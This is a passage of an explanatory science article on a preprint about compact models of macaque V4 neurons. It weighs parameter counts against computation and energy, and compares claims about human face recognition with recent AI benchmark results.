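In the preprint's closest test of robustness, slight alterations to a photograph strongly changed real V4 neurons' responses, although the picture still looked much the same. An AI system that copied these neurons might therefore be sensitive to such alterations too, rather than more robust. If people see the same object in both versions, their robustness probably comes from combining many neurons or from later brain areas.

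It may also come from motion. Kar tested people, macaque IT neurons and artificial networks on moving scenes with disrupted appearance but intact motion. People and IT neurons did well, while most networks trained to recognise things in videos did poorly. Networks that learn to predict what comes next did much better. This suggests that learning from how scenes change matters more for this kind of robustness than having few parameters.

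Researchers could test the claim directly by training two recognition networks of the same size on the same pictures, with early filters from the compact models in only one network. They could then compare the networks on clear pictures and on blurred, foggy or unusual ones. For self-driving cars, the test would also need moving scenes and a count of missed pedestrians.

### Why few parameters do not mean low power

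NPR introduced the study by contrasting the brain, which uses less power than a light bulb, with AI systems that "guzzle electricity". Hamilton presents the result as a hint of how brains do so much with so little. But the preprint doesn't measure energy use, and parameter count is a poor substitute because a convolutional network uses each filter weight many times per picture.

Take the compact model with 13,140 weights that served as an example earlier. Its first layer has only 3,750 weights but applies them at 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions, which takes 47 million multiplications. The second layer adds about 12 million and the rest little more than 1 million, for a total of about 60 million. The same calculation for other networks gives:

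| Network | Parameters | Multiplications per picture |
|---|---|---|
| One compact model | 13,000 | 60 million |
| 219 separate compact models | 2.9 million | 13 billion |
| One small shared network for all 219 neurons | 220,000 | 100 million |
| ResNet50 | 25 million | 4 billion |

ResNet50 has about 1,900 times as many parameters as a compact model but needs only about 70 times as many multiplications. Running all 219 compact models takes about three times as much computation as running ResNet50, even though together they have far fewer parameters. The shared network needs much less computation because it computes its early maps once for all the neurons. Having fewer parameters saves some energy, since a chip fetches fewer numbers from memory, but the amount would have to be measured on real hardware.

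The brain can't reuse a filter in this way, and it needs energy for spikes, synapses and keeping its cells alive. The compact models don't represent any of this energy use. To show that shared early features explain the brain's low power use, researchers would have to estimate how many spikes and synapses V4 needs with shared features and how many it would need if each neuron had its own early circuit.

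### Chklovskii's view and the recognition of faces

Mitya Chklovskii, a group leader at the Flatiron Institute in New York who did not take part in the study, told NPR that compact, biology-inspired models could lead to "more powerful and more humanlike artificial intelligence". But he does not think shrinking AI systems will be enough to match the brain. He gives the example of people recognising a friend's face from any distance or angle, even if the friend has a suntan or a new haircut. According to NPR's online story, AI struggles with such tasks even on supercomputers.

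This is out of date as a general claim about faces. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a search for his own 2004 portrait among photographs of 12 million other people. Recent algorithms ranked the portrait first when they searched with a photograph of him from 2021, one taken in shadow, or one with his head turned 90 degrees. Some pictures still failed, including one for which only one algorithm found the portrait, ranking it 15th.

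One man's photographs can't establish an error rate, but Dunn, Varela and colleagues (2025) also describe face-recognition networks as at least equal to the very best people in *Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition*. However, in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, Ramon and Vowels (2026) regard it as an open question how such people compare with the software.

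Grother considers software far better than people at recognising strangers, but thinks people may do better with those they know well, so Chklovskii may still be right about friends. A fair test would compare people who know the person pictured with software given many earlier photographs of that person.

General-purpose AI models do have visual weaknesses, though of a different kind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that are easy for people. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The tasks come in groups of four similar versions, and when a model had to get all four versions right four times each, the five best averaged about 86%.

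Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. More reasoning raised the consistent score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but by only 3 on visual tasks. However, Kelly and colleagues built the test from tasks that at least one earlier model had failed, and none of the tasks involves recognising a person's face.

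AI models perform unevenly on other vision tests. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), they answered between 4.6% and 27.5% of the counting questions correctly. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which requires repeatedly searching a picture, three people averaged 96.1% and the best model scored 10.6%. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. But on *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about which objects are closer or further left. People scored 87.2% on a different selection of questions.

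Hamilton reported on the radio that Chklovskii attributes the human advantage to brains taking in something like video, and so seeing the same face at different times and places. Face-recognition software succeeds with still photographs, which suggests that video isn't essential for recognizing faces. Kar's results give the explanation more support for moving scenes.

Chklovskii also suggests updating the foundations of artificial networks, which he says rest on a twentieth-century understanding of the brain. Active looking may be one thing to add, since the compact models receive a whole picture at once and cannot choose where to look. Dunn and colleagues tracked the eyes of 37 people with exceptional face recognition and 68 typical viewers, reconstructed what each person's retina had taken in, and fed the reconstructions to nine face-recognition networks. The networks identified faces more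 accurately from what the exceptional group had looked at, even after the researchers accounted for how much of the face each person had seen.

### From still pictures to video

Pecchia says the team is now extending the models from single images to sequences such as videos. This could help explain how the visual system follows movement and picks out important details in changing scenes.

Extending the model to video will take new recordings, because the existing ones used only still images. The team would first have to show monkeys videos and train a new large model on the responses. A single spike count would no longer be enough, and counts over shorter windows are noisier. A neuron that fires 50 spikes per second produces about 5 spikes in 100 milliseconds, but an average of only 0.5 in 10 milliseconds.

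The small models would also grow if they processed video, because a first-layer filter that covers five frames instead of one picture needs 375 weights instead of 75. Feedback within the network might carry information from one frame to the next with fewer weights. Cowley and colleagues write in the preprint that feedback would be straightforward to add, because a large model can supply almost unlimited training examples, and that it might make the models smaller.

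The team does not appear to have published a video model by early December 2026, and the follow-up by Gondur and colleagues again uses still pictures. Other groups already work with video in mice, including the group behind the mouse foundation model. In *Movie reconstruction from mouse visual cortex activity*, Bauer, Margrie and Clopath (2026) reconstruct the film a mouse watched from the activity of its visual cortex. This shows that the activity contains detailed information about how a scene changes, but a compact model of V4 would still have to show how individual neurons extract that information.
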